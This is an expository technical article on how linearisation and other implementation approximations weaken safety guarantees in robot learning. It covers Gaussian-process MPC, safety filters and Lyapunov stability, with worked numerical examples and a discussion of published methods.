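# How far linearisation and other approximations weaken safety guarantees in robot learning

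## What does a safety guarantee for a learning robot promise?

Safe robot learning studies robots that improve their own control from data while staying within limits. For example, a drone might learn the effect of an unfamiliar payload without touching the walls, or an arm might refine its motion next to a person. The field draws on control theory, which uses a model of a machine to prove things about its behaviour, and on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns to act well by trial and error. Many of the field's algorithms come with a safety guarantee, which is a proven statement that, under listed assumptions, constraints hold or the system stays stable, either always or with a stated probability.

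The proofs apply to the algorithm as written. Engineers who need it to run many times a second on a robot usually simplify it first. They replace nonlinear functions with linear ones, treat dependent measurements as independent, use a round number where the theorem has a formula, or run a continuous-time rule at a fixed rate. The proof does not always cover the simplified version, and the robot's behaviour may not show whether it does.

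### The system and its constraints

The usual starting point is a model in discrete time steps k:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The state x contains the quantities that determine the robot's future motion, typically positions and velocities. The input u is the command, such as a motor thrust, and w is a disturbance, such as noise. The dynamics function f gives the next state from x, u and w. A controller, or policy, is a rule that chooses u based on x. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits f into a part the designer knows beforehand and a part the robot must learn from data.

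Safety requirements are written as inequalities of the form c(x, u, w) ≤ 0. For a self-driving car, c could be how far the car has crossed the edge of its lane. Constraint satisfaction means that the inequality holds at every step, and Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of strength for guarantees of it.

- **Level I, encouraged.** The designer makes violations expensive, or keeps their expected total over a run below a budget. Violations can still happen.
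- **Level II, probabilistic.** The inequality holds with probability at least p.
- **Level III, hard.** The inequality holds at all times.

A single robot often combines levels, with hard limits on its motor commands and softer ones on its position. For Level II, the review states the probability of satisfying each constraint at each time step. A robot that satisfies a constraint with 99 per cent probability at each of 100 steps can therefore still violate it on most runs. If the steps were independent, the chance of a run without a violation would be 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent.

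### Stability and invariance

Stability means, roughly, that the motion stays near a desired equilibrium or returns to it. An equilibrium is a state in which the controlled system would rest if nothing disturbed it. The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Usually V decreases only in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the controller brings the system back to the equilibrium. The states where V is below a chosen value give a cautious estimate of this region, provided they form a bounded set that lies wholly inside the neighbourhood where V decreases.

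Learned models are never exact, so a learning robot needs a weaker condition. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, put the model error into w together with the external disturbances and require, with the equilibrium at zero,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α(‖x(k)‖) + σ(‖w(k)‖)

where α and σ are increasing functions that vanish at zero. Far from the equilibrium the first term wins and V falls. Close in, the second term can push V up again. The robot therefore ends up somewhere in a neighbourhood of its target, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the size of the error. Any error that the designer forgot to put into w is missing from this calculation.

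A robot that satisfies its constraints now is not guaranteed to be able to keep satisfying them. Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a wall five metres away, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2a) = 10 metres to stop, so a collision is already certain even though the car has not yet touched the wall. Control theorists therefore work with an invariant safe set, which is a set of states, all within the constraints, that the controlled system never leaves once it is inside. If the controller has not yet been chosen, every state in the set must have at least one permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. For the car, the set contains all combinations of speed and distance in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance.

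### Gaussian processes, predictive control and safety filters

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, and robot learners use it to estimate the unknown part of the dynamics together with an uncertainty at each input. The user picks a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs z and z′ should resemble each other, where z stands for state and input together. Conditioning on the data then gives a mean and a variance at any z:

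μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(z)

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points, k(z) contains those between z and the data, y contains the measured errors of the prior model, and λ² is the noise variance. Safe algorithms plan as if the truth lay inside the band μ ± βσ. The second formula does not include y, so with the kernel settings fixed, measurements that contradict the model shift the mean but narrow the band just as much as measurements at the same inputs that confirm it.

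Both formulas assume that the noise is Gaussian and i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the samples do not influence one another and all come from one distribution. Robot data often violate this assumption, since a gust that pushes a drone at one instant is usually still blowing at the next. Some statistical methods need only exchangeability, the weaker condition that the order of the samples carries no information. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. The practical test of a band or interval is its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the true value. A nominal 95 per cent interval that contains the true value in only 70 per cent of cases is overconfident, regardless of how it was derived.

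Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a constrained trajectory over a short horizon. An optimiser finds the sequence of inputs that minimises an objective while keeping the predicted states within the constraints. The robot applies only the first input, then plans again from the newly measured state. When the model is uncertain, the plan must account for the reachable set after each step i, which contains every state the robot could be in after i steps. Computing this set exactly is rarely practical, so designers enclose it in a simple set, often an ellipsoid. The sequence of these simple sets along the plan forms a tube, and designers tighten the constraints by its width. If the planned path stays 30 centimetres from a wall and the tube extends 20 centimetres towards it, the robot cannot hit the wall, as long as the tube contains the reachable sets. The plan must also end in an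 invariant safe set, within which the robot can remain indefinitely.

A safety filter works with any controller, including a neural network about which nobody has proved anything. It takes the proposed command and solves a small optimisation problem for the closest command that keeps the robot safe. One common way to express "safe" is a control barrier function (CBF), a function b that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. In discrete time the filter can demand

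b(x(k+1)) − b(x(k)) ≥ −γ b(x(k)), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

which rearranges to b(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x(k)). A state that starts with b ≥ 0 keeps b ≥ 0 for ever. For the braking car, b could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A predictive safety filter does without an explicit b and uses MPC instead: it lets a command through if it can find a backup trajectory from the resulting state into a known safe set.

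### The form of a guarantee

All these tools lead to theorems of one shape, and Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, give a clear specimen. They call a system δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, state and input satisfy their constraints at every step of the whole operation. This is a much stronger demand than a probability per step. Their assumptions include the following: the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth, in the sense that a certain norm belonging to the kernel stays below a known number; the noise has light tails; and the designer already has a backup controller with a region that the robot never leaves under its command. They concede that such a region is difficult to find for general systems. In outline:

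if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then Pr(constraints hold at every step) ≥ 1 − δ.

The number δ accounts for bad luck within the assumptions, such as an unlucky draw of noise, but not for the chance that an assumption is false. An engineer who is 80 per cent sure of the assumptions and has a 99 per cent theorem can claim only that the overall probability of safety is at least 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 per cent. If one of the Aᵢ is false, the theorem is still true but gives no bound on the probability of safety. Claiming a weaker guarantee, such as 95 per cent, for a small violation would require a further theorem about how the bound changes with the size of the violation.

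*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of RL methods that must respect constraints at every step, lists each method's assumptions next to its guarantee. One of these methods, RL-CBF, places a barrier-function filter behind an RL policy. According to the survey, its guarantee relies strongly on the designer knowing a nominal model in which the command enters linearly, and on the learned Gaussian process giving trustworthy confidence intervals.

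### Assumptions and approximations

Some assumptions in a safety proof are factual claims about the robot and its surroundings. The most common example is a known Lipschitz constant, an upper bound L on how fast a function can change per unit of input, so that ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b. The designer may well be right that the true dynamics respect the chosen L, but no finite set of measurements can confirm it, because the function could be steeper between the measured points.

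Linearisation is different because a designer who applies it to a nonlinear robot knows it introduces an error. It replaces a nonlinear function with its first-order Taylor expansion around a chosen point, and the error is called the remainder. The open questions are how large the remainder is and whether the proof includes it.

Koller and colleagues do include it. They linearise the known part of the dynamics around a point z̄, hold the learned correction constant near that point, and bound the resulting error in each component of the next state by

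βσ(z̄) + (L₁/2)‖z − z̄‖² + L₂‖z − z̄‖

The first term is the GP's uncertainty. The second bounds the remainder, with L₁ a Lipschitz constant of the gradient of the known dynamics, and the third bounds the error from holding the correction constant, with L₂ a Lipschitz constant of the unknown part. The method inflates its ellipsoids by this sum at every prediction step, so each ellipsoid still encloses the true next state with the promised probability. This is an accounted approximation. Accounting for an approximation often requires new assumptions about the system, and here, besides accepting wider ellipsoids, the designer has to know L₁ and L₂.

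Brunke and colleagues describe a model-based RL method whose practical version uses a grid of discrete states to keep the computation manageable. This version keeps the stability guarantee but explores less efficiently. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) deals with barrier functions that are learned from data and take both state and command as arguments. Learning errors can invalidate such a function, so the proposed remedy is to tighten the state constraints beforehand and relax the barrier condition by an amount tied to the error. The analysis covers two of the paper's three learning methods, but not the one based on RL.

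An unaccounted approximation is a simplification in the implementation whose error the proof does not include. MPC with GP models is the standard example. The GP's uncertainty is Gaussian for one step, but a Gaussian pushed through nonlinear dynamics is no longer Gaussian, so multi-step prediction needs an approximation, and linearisation is a popular choice. To reach real-time speed, designers often simplify again, for instance by holding the GP's covariances fixed over the whole horizon. Brunke and colleagues warn that these steps can make the controller violate the probabilistic constraints it is supposed to enforce. Koller and colleagues had objected three years earlier that controllers with approximate propagation often work in practice, but nobody has proved them safe.

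### Why the failure is silent

When an unaccounted-for approximation goes wrong, the software gives no warning, because it checks only the simplified problem. Suppose the braking car's filter uses a stopping distance linearised around 6 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the linear formula gives 8.4 metres, but the true distance is 10. If the wall is 9 metres away, the optimiser correctly solves the problem it was given and returns "feasible", because 9 exceeds 8.4, and the filter passes the state as safe. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it hits the wall at about 3 metres per second.

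If the wall is instead 12 metres away, the filter makes the same faulty calculation and its proof is still void, but the car stops with two metres to spare. A void proof removes a reason to believe the robot is safe without giving any reason to believe it is unsafe. The robot may have a safety margin elsewhere, such as an assumed disturbance bound far larger than any real disturbance.

In their benchmark, Brunke and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to stabilise itself without crossing a diagonal boundary, and gave its controllers a model with mass and inertia at 150 per cent of the true values. A linear MPC that relied on this model soon crossed the boundary, while a GP-based MPC using 800 samples from a couple of minutes of data stayed within it. The GP-based MPC followed a published method that their review cites for both linearised propagation and fixed covariances. One simulated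 manoeuvre is weak evidence of safety in general, but it shows why practitioners keep using controllers with these approximations.

### An open problem, five years on

Brunke and colleagues close their review with four open challenges. The fourth is that guarantees often rest on assumptions that are hard to verify before a robot operates, such as a known Lipschitz constant or a bounded set of disturbances. They add that implementers make further approximations, such as linearisation and treating data as i.i.d. Gaussian samples. They ask for systematic ways to verify these assumptions and approximations, or to quantify their impact, with as little data as possible.

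The 2026 tutorial, which shares two authors with that review, allows a check on what has changed. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the main families of methods with the prior knowledge that each requires and the guarantees that it can support. In condensed form:

| Method family | What the designer must supply or assume | Guarantees it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Dynamics that are linear, at least locally, or known basis functions | Robust stability; robust or probabilistic constraint satisfaction |
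| Neural-network model | Network architecture; optionally physical structure or Lipschitz bounds | Stability through Lipschitz or similar bounds |
| Bayesian linear regression | Basis functions, Gaussian prior, i.i.d. noise | Probabilistic or worst-case constraint satisfaction; overconfident if the basis functions are wrong |
| Gaussian process | Prior mean, kernel, Gaussian prior, i.i.d. noise | Probabilistic constraint satisfaction; stability through robust invariant sets |
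| Feedback gain computed directly from data | Linear time-invariant system, or known basis functions; sufficiently varied data | Stability; computable regions of attraction |
| Model-free RL | Little beyond a reward and a definition of states and actions | None of its own |
| Model-based RL | The same, with optional model structure | Safety through added Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, filters or soft constraints |
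| Imitation of an expert or of an MPC | An expert to copy | Constraint satisfaction through robustness margins or projection |
| Bayesian optimisation of controller settings | Controller structure; GP prior on performance | Those of the chosen controller; safe tuning under constraints |

Methods that assume less prior knowledge generally give weaker guarantees, and model-free RL, which assumes the least, gives none unless someone adds a filter or a similar device. Both families of probabilistic models still rely on the i.i.d. assumption. Schoellig and colleagues explain that researchers make this assumption, often in Gaussian form, to make the problem tractable. They also stress that stability guarantees hold only under their respective assumptions.

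The table has no column for what implementers do afterwards. The tutorial describes those steps in its text, where multi-step GP prediction still uses linearisation or a comparable scheme, sometimes also ignoring correlations between successive GP evaluations. For future work, the tutorial calls for reliable uncertainty estimates and for benchmarks that measure safety and robustness. It does not separately repeat the 2021 request for a way to quantify the harm an approximation does.

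## What does linearising the dynamics do to predicted safety margins?

Nonlinear dynamics give a robot's reachable sets shapes that are hard to compute. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in their review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, count the propagation of uncertainty over the planning horizon among the method's three main challenges. Linearisation reduces each prediction step to a few matrix products, but the predicted set can then stay within a safety limit that the true set crosses.

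### How a planner moves uncertainty forward

A planner of this kind describes each future state by a centre z and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each state variable, and the other entries describe how the errors in two variables vary together. To predict one step ahead, the planner

1. puts the centre through the full nonlinear model, z⁺ = f(z, u);
2. computes the Jacobian A, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state, at the centre;
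3. updates the spread by Σ⁺ = AΣAᵀ + W, where W is the covariance of the noise and model uncertainty that enter during the step;
4. tightens each constraint by a multiple of the standard deviation that Σ⁺ gives in the direction of that constraint.

The covariance update assumes that a deviation δ from the centre becomes Aδ one step later. If δ has covariance Σ, Aδ has covariance AΣAᵀ, so the formula is exact when f is linear. Separately, adding W assumes that new errors are independent of old ones. Robust planners apply the same algebra to hard sets instead of probabilities, because a linear map turns an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q into one with shape matrix AQAᵀ.

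### The size of the remainder

For a single component of f, the difference between the function and its linearisation at z is

f(z + δ) − f(z) − ∇f(z)ᵀδ = ∫₀¹ [∇f(z + sδ) − ∇f(z)]ᵀ δ ds

The bracket is the change in the gradient between the centre and a point part of the way towards z + δ. If L₁ is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, that change is at most L₁s‖δ‖, so the integrand is at most L₁s‖δ‖². The integral of s from 0 to 1 is one half, which gives

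|remainder| ≤ (L₁/2)‖δ‖²

In a tube of radius r, the remainder is at most L₁r²/2. This bound grows in proportion to r², while the linear part of the prediction grows in proportion to r, so halving the uncertainty cuts the bound to a quarter. A linearised planner can therefore work well with a good model and little noise but fail when the noise doubles.

The scalar system f(x) = x + x²/2 has slope 2 at x = 1, where f(1) = 1.5. If the state lies within 0.2 of x = 1, the linear prediction is 1.5 ± 0.4, or 1.10 to 1.90. The true range is f(0.8) = 1.12 to f(1.2) = 1.92. If the robot has to stay below 1.91, a planner that relies on the linear prediction certifies a plan that can break the limit. The upper end of the prediction is 0.02 too low, which is the largest error the bound allows, since L₁ = 1 and ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

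In this case, the linear and true intervals are both 0.8 wide, but the true one sits 0.02 higher. The planner therefore overstates the margin to an upper limit and understates the margin to a lower one. With the opposite curvature, it would do the reverse. Linearisation can also get the width badly wrong. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the slope is zero, so the linear formula predicts no spread.

Linearisation also makes a probabilistic planner underestimate the chance of crossing the limit. Suppose the initial state is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the planner keeps two standard deviations clear of a limit at 1.90. The linear model predicts a 2.3 per cent chance of ending above the limit, but the true chance is 2.8 per cent. Checking only the overall coverage would not reveal this error. Fewer outcomes than predicted fall below 1.10, so the interval from 1.10 to 1.90 still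 contains about 95.4 per cent of outcomes, as the linear model predicts.

### Growth over the horizon

The error from one step carries into the next. In the second step of the example, the linear tube starts with its centre at 1.5 and a radius of 0.4. The centre moves to 2.625 and the slope is 2.5, so the predicted upper edge is 3.625. The true upper edge is f(1.92), or 3.763, which is 0.138 higher. The new remainder, ½ × 0.4², accounts for 0.080 of this gap. The other 0.058 comes from the first step's error of 0.02, which the steep dynamics amplify almost threefold.

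| Steps ahead | Upper edge of linear tube | Upper edge of true set | Gap | True chance of passing the linear edge (nominally 2.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.900 | 1.920 | 0.020 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3.625 | 3.763 | 0.138 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 9.695 | 10.844 | 1.149 | 5.4% |

In general, if e(k) is the gap after k steps, r(k) the radius of the linear tube and a the steepest slope inside the true set, then

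e(k+1) ≤ a e(k) + (L₁/2) r(k)²

When the dynamics stretch deviations by a factor a at every step, the tube's radius grows like aᵏ and each new remainder grows like a²ᵏ, so linearised tubes become less accurate over long horizons for unstable systems such as a balancing robot.

Feedback can shrink both the predicted set and the linearisation remainder. Suppose the command u adds to the next state, and the planner includes a correction u = −1.5(x − 1) in the first step. The slope drops from 2 to 0.5, and the set's radius falls from 0.2 to 0.12 over that step, including the remainder. If later corrections also hold the slope at 0.5, the remainders over three steps are 0.020, 0.007 and 0.002. The planner has to reserve some of its command authority for these corrections, 0.3 units of u in the first step alone. Koller and colleagues build such feedback into their tube because sets predicted under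 fixed command sequences can quickly grow unreasonably large.

### Adding the remainder back

One classical way to account for the remainder is to treat it as a disturbance. As Brunke and colleagues describe it, tube-based MPC typically combines a linear nominal model with a known, bounded set that covers whatever the model leaves out. A designer can include the remainder in that set, but the set must then cover the largest remainder anywhere in the operating region. If the region in the example runs from 0 to 2 and the planner keeps one linear model around x = 1, the largest remainder is 0.5. The predicted upper edge after one step is then 2.4, compared with the true 1.92. It also lies outside the region where the 0.5 bound holds, so the calculation cannot continue to a second step.

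Koller and colleagues instead compute the remainder bound from the current size of the tube. Starting from an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, their method

- maps the ellipsoid through the linearised model, which gives the shape matrix AQAᵀ;
- finds the largest distance l between the centre and any point of the ellipsoid;
- evaluates the method's error bound at that distance, which gives each state variable a half-width of βσ + L₁l²/2 + L₂l;
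- encloses the resulting box in an ellipsoid;
- encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, which becomes the starting set for the next step.

The last operation uses a standard formula. The sum of two ellipsoids with shape matrices Q₁ and Q₂ fits inside the ellipsoid with shape matrix (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂ for any c > 0. Choosing c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂) minimises the trace of this matrix.

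In the scalar example, without model uncertainty, the repaired radius after one step is 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.42. The upper edge is 1.92, so the planner correctly rejects the limit of 1.91. After two steps, the repaired tube runs from 1.487 to 3.763 and the true set from 1.747 to 3.763. The tube's upper edge is exact because the curvature is constant, but its lower edge is 0.26 too low. The tube becomes more conservative if the designer does not know L₁ exactly. With the cautious guess L₁ = 2, the first upper edge would be 1.94, and the planner would reject a limit of 1.93 even though the robot can never reach it.

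The overestimate also grows with the number of dimensions, because an ellipsoid that encloses an n-dimensional box and keeps its proportions needs half-axes at least √n times the box's half-widths. This factor is 2 for a system with four state variables and about 3.5 for a drone with twelve. The term L₂l, which covers the constant correction, can also outweigh the remainder, because it shrinks in proportion to the radius rather than to its square. With both constants equal to 1 and a radius of 0.1, the remainder bound is 0.005 and the error from the constant correction is 0.1. Koller and colleagues mention that linearising the GP's mean as well would make the tube less conservative, but they leave this out of their exposition for clarity.

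The robot stays safe even if the tube is too wide, because when the planner finds no acceptable plan, the robot follows the rest of its previous one and then switches to the backup controller. However, a tube that is too wide gives the robot fewer opportunities to explore.

Koller and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. The learner started with 25 samples from the safe region, then chose the most informative experiments for which it could still plan a way back. With a planning horizon of one step, it could go only one step outside the safe region, and the information it gained soon levelled off. A horizon of four steps gave the best exploration. At five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the planner became too cautious, at least until it had gathered more data.

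The experiment does not show how much of that caution came from the remainder. The prior model was a linear approximation of the pendulum, with too little mass and no friction, so its gradient was constant. If the runs followed the published equations, L₁ was zero and the extra width came from the other two terms. The runs also fixed β at 2 instead of using the theorem's value. The results report information gained and do not count how often a tube without the corrections would have failed.

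In a second set of runs, Koller and colleagues had the planner compute two trajectories that shared their first command. The safe trajectory used the full tube. The other was used only to find informative states, and its predictions were cruder. They took the GP's mean and variance at each predicted centre and ignored the spread carried over from earlier steps. Using both trajectories gathered more information than using the safe one alone at every horizon except the one-step horizon. An error in the crude prediction can waste an experiment, but the safe trajectory still has to satisfy all the constraints.

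### A tube for neural-network models

GPs become slow with large datasets, so much of model-based RL instead uses a probabilistic ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variances describe noise, and disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) builds a predictive safety filter called UPSi from such an ensemble.

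Besides the usual conditions on the backup plan, UPSi requires the whole tube to stay in a "certain set", where the networks largely agree. It measures agreement as the share of the total predictive variance that comes from noise, which is 0.9 if the noise variance is 9 and the variance from disagreement is 1. The theory assumes that, inside the certain set, the model's mean is correct and its noise variance is not too small. The tube therefore covers noise and linearisation error but not bias in the model.

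Frauenknecht and colleagues propagate the mean through the averaged networks and the covariance P through their linearisation, F = A + BK. Here A and B are the Jacobians with respect to state and command, and K is the gain of a feedback controller that acts along the plan. They warn that this step can lead to a systematic underestimation of P, so that the tube might no longer contain every possible outcome. They bound the error by

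e = (εL₁/2)(√λ(P) + √λ(KPKᵀ))² + εL_w √(λ(P) + λ(KPKᵀ))

where λ is the largest eigenvalue, ε bounds the squared size of the noise, and L_w is a Lipschitz constant for the way the noise level changes with state and command. The expression √(ελ(P)) is the longest half-axis of the tube, so the part with L₁ is again L₁r²/2, with a radius that includes deviations in the command as well as in the state. The part with L_w covers the error from using the noise level at the centre for the whole tube.

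Including command deviations can make this bound very conservative. In the scalar example with feedback, a state radius of 0.2 and a gain of 1.5 give a bound of ½ × (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.125, although the true remainder is at most 0.02. The radius after one step would be 0.225 instead of 0.12, so the tube would appear to grow when it actually shrinks. The general bound does not account for the command entering linearly, so it includes curvature that does not exist.

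The filter then inflates the linear prediction. With Q = FPFᵀ + Σ̄, where Σ̄ is the ensemble's estimate of the noise covariance, the next covariance is

P⁺ = (1 + b)Q + (1 + 1/b)(e²/ε)I, with b = √(n e² / (ε tr Q))

For a single state variable, this adds e to the half-width of the tube. The width also depends on the formula for Q, which is a sum of covariances in the main text but a wider sum of ellipsoids in the supplement's full proof. If the inherited half-width is 3 centimetres and the noise adds at most 4, combining covariances gives 5 centimetres, but a proof about all possible disturbances must allow for the worst case of 7.

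Frauenknecht and colleagues compared the tube with sampled trajectories of a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 rollouts, assumed that the noise bound and Lipschitz constants were known, and simulated the system 100,000 times from one starting state. The full tube contained the sampled trajectories throughout. The tube without the linearisation error contained what they call the vast majority of them, but they give no percentage.

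This is direct evidence that the inflation closes a real gap, at least on one trajectory. With no escapes in 100,000 independent runs, the chance of an escape per run is below about 0.003 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, for that starting state and noise distribution. Random sampling rarely produces the worst disturbance at every step, so the true reachable set may extend beyond the sampled one. The conditions also favoured linearisation, because the remainder scales with the square of the spread, and the noise could shift the state by only about 0.011 per step, in the simulation's mixed units, when the pole was upright.

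### What the practical filter leaves out

Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified UPSi for their RL experiments, changing much more than the linearisation remainder, and stated that the simplifications break its formal guarantees. They wanted a filter that needs little knowledge of the system, and they also cite lower conservatism and less computation as reasons.

| Ingredient of the theory | Practical version | Consequence |
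|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants of the gradient, noise level and certainty measure | All zero | No remainder in the tube; only its centre has to stay in the certain set |
| Feedback along the plan | None | On an unstable system, the predicted spread grows faster |
| Sum of ellipsoids | Sum of covariances | A narrower tube |
| Bound ε on the real noise | Tuned value | The tube contains only a chosen share of predicted outcomes |
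| Terminal set in which the robot can stay for ever | Set fitted to earlier solutions | No proof that the robot can stay there |
| Hard constraints | Soft constraints with heavy penalties | The solver can return a plan that breaks a limit |
| Safe controller at the end of the backup plan | The RL policy's own command | No protection if the solver keeps failing |

Setting the Lipschitz constant of the gradient to zero means assuming that the dynamics are linear, but those of a cart-pole and a drone are not. Some of the other changes may compensate for this. For example, a tube without feedback can be much wider than one with it. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the simplified tube captures the simulated outcomes well if ε is large enough.

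With the chosen values of ε, the ellipsoid contains 70 per cent of the predicted probability for a pendulum, 95 per cent for the cart-pole and 40 per cent for a drone. The drone's figure is low because its ellipsoid has twelve dimensions. For a limit on one variable, such as the roll angle, the relevant measure is the number of standard deviations between the centre and the limit. This is √ε, or about 3.2 for the drone, 3.1 for the cart-pole and 1.6 for the pendulum. When a plan runs right up to a limit, the model's predicted chance of crossing it at that step is under 0.1 per cent for the drone and about 6 per cent for the pendulum, before any error from linearisation.

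Frauenknecht and colleagues compared UPSi with XMPSC, a 2024 safety filter by Gronauer and colleagues that also uses probabilistic ensembles. UPSi produced fewer constraint violations in all three simulated tasks, with larger improvements on the cart-pole and the drone, and the policies earned similar rewards. They plot the violations but give no table of counts. They did not test a related filter by Güzelkaya and colleagues because it resembles XMPSC and has no published code.

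They do tabulate how often the solver failed to find a plan during training:

| Task | UPSi | XMPSC |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% of steps | 0.56% |
| Cart-pole | 0.75% | 7.15% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% |

A solver failure is different from a safety violation. After a failure, the robot normally follows an earlier plan and may stay safe. A violation can still occur under a plan that the solver accepts if the tube is too small.

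UPSi also intervened more than XMPSC. In evaluation runs on the drone, it changed 81 to 100 per cent of the policy's commands, though often only slightly, while XMPSC changed at most 39 per cent. Each optimisation for the drone took 10 to 26 seconds, far too slow for flight, whereas the pendulum version could run up to 25 times a second.

Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that XMPSC did worse because nothing stops it from exploiting model errors where data are scarce, a problem that grows with the number of dimensions. This fits the pattern across the tasks. UPSi's improvement cannot come from accounting for the remainder, because the version used in these runs had no remainder term. The comparison shows that a filter can be safer than its predecessor even when its proof does not hold, but it does not show how many of UPSi's remaining violations the full tube would have prevented.

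### Two errors at once in the quadrotor benchmark

In the quadrotor benchmark of Brunke and colleagues, the linear MPC did worse than the GP-based one, but the benchmark does not isolate the effect of linearisation. Both controllers started from the same wrong mass and inertia, and only the GP-based one had data to correct them. If a controller computes its hover thrust from a mass 50 per cent too high, the real quadrotor accelerates upwards at half of g, or about 4.9 metres per second squared, until feedback corrects it. An error of that size could carry the linear MPC across the boundary even if the quadrotor's dynamics were linear. The method behind the GP-based MPC also uses linearisation. To measure the effect of linearisation alone, an experimenter would have to give two controllers the same learned model and the same noise, let only one add the linearisation remainder to its tube,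 and count how often each crosses the boundary.

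## How far from its operating point does a linear design stay stable?

Designers also use linearisation before any planning starts, when they compute a robot's feedback gains from a linear model around one operating point, such as a drone in hover or a pole standing upright. The model's eigenvalues determine whether it is stable, and the result holds for every starting state. On the real robot, the result holds only inside the region of attraction, whose size cannot be determined from the eigenvalues.

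### Lyapunov's indirect method

Suppose the system dx/dt = f(x) has an equilibrium at zero, and let A be the Jacobian of f there. Lyapunov's indirect method guarantees that if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, all trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it. In discrete time, the condition is that every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle.

The proof shows what "close enough" depends on. When A is stable, every positive definite matrix Q has a positive definite partner P with AᵀP + PA = −Q. Taking V = xᵀPx as the Lyapunov function gives, along the true motion,

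dV/dt = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀP r(x)

where r is the remainder, with norm at most L₁‖x‖²/2. The first term scales with the square of the distance from the equilibrium and the second with at most its cube, so V is certain to fall wherever

0 < ‖x‖ < λmin(Q) / (λmax(P) L₁)

Here λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Any set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside this ball lies in the region of attraction. The theorem guarantees only that some such set exists. The designer needs L₁ to find its size, and L₁ cannot be computed from A.

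The system dx/dt = −x + x³ has the linearisation dx/dt = −x, which converges to 0 from every starting point. In the true system the two terms cancel at |x| = 1, and beyond that the cubic term is larger, so the state moves away from 0. A trajectory that starts at 1.1 reaches infinity within 0.88 time units, when the linear model predicts 0.46. The formula above certifies |x| < 0.58, a little over half of the true region of |x| < 1. The linearisation would be the same if the cubic term were 100x³, which would shrink the true region to |x| < 0.1, or −x³, which would extend it to every x.

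### A motor that is too weak

Physical limits on the command can matter more than curvature. For example, suppose a motor must keep a pendulum upright. At an angle θ from upright, gravity exerts a torque of mgl sin θ. If the motor can supply at most 0.5 mgl, half of gravity's peak torque, it cannot lift the pendulum from rest at any angle larger than 30°, since sin 30° is one half.

A linear design that leaves out the torque limit does not show this. The law u = −2mglθ, with some damping, stabilises the linear model from every angle. At 40 degrees it requires a torque of 1.4 mgl, but the motor can deliver only 0.5 mgl. Gravity pulls with 0.64 mgl, so the pendulum falls. A pendulum that is already moving away from upright can be caught only from smaller angles. If it is one metre long, with its mass at the tip and no friction, full torque cannot catch it once it passes upright at more than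 about 90 degrees per second. At 20 degrees from upright, the highest outward speed from which it can recover is about 30 degrees per second.

The design fails because a limited motor behaves exactly like an unlimited one close to upright, so derivatives taken at the equilibrium contain no information about the limit. Replacing sin θ with θ does not cause the failure, since θ is larger than sin θ and the linear model therefore overestimates the effect of gravity.

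### Fitting a linear model to a nonlinear robot

A designer who does not know the matrices in x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) can estimate them by least squares, but the estimate contains an error from noise and a bias from curvature. For example, the system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k)³ + u(k) is unstable at zero without control because its slope there is 1.2. An experimenter who starts it at x = ±0.5 with u = 0 records next states of ±0.475 plus noise, and fits a slope of 0.95. A million repetitions average out the noise but leave the slope at 0.95. The designer would conclude that the system returns to zero by itself, but it settles about 0.45 away from zero.

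Xin, She and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data*, bound both errors. Their experiments last a single step each and start at distance q from the equilibrium, in alternating directions. Without regularisation, the error in the fitted matrices after N experiments is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C₁σ/(q√N) + C₂κq

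where σ is the noise level, κ measures the curvature, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the number of states and commands, and C₁ also on δ. With q fixed, more data shrink only the first term. Reducing q shrinks the second, but it also weakens the signal relative to the noise. The best compromise reduces q in proportion to N^(−1/4), and the total error then falls at the same rate. Halving it takes 16 times as many experiments, compared with four times as many on a truly linear system.

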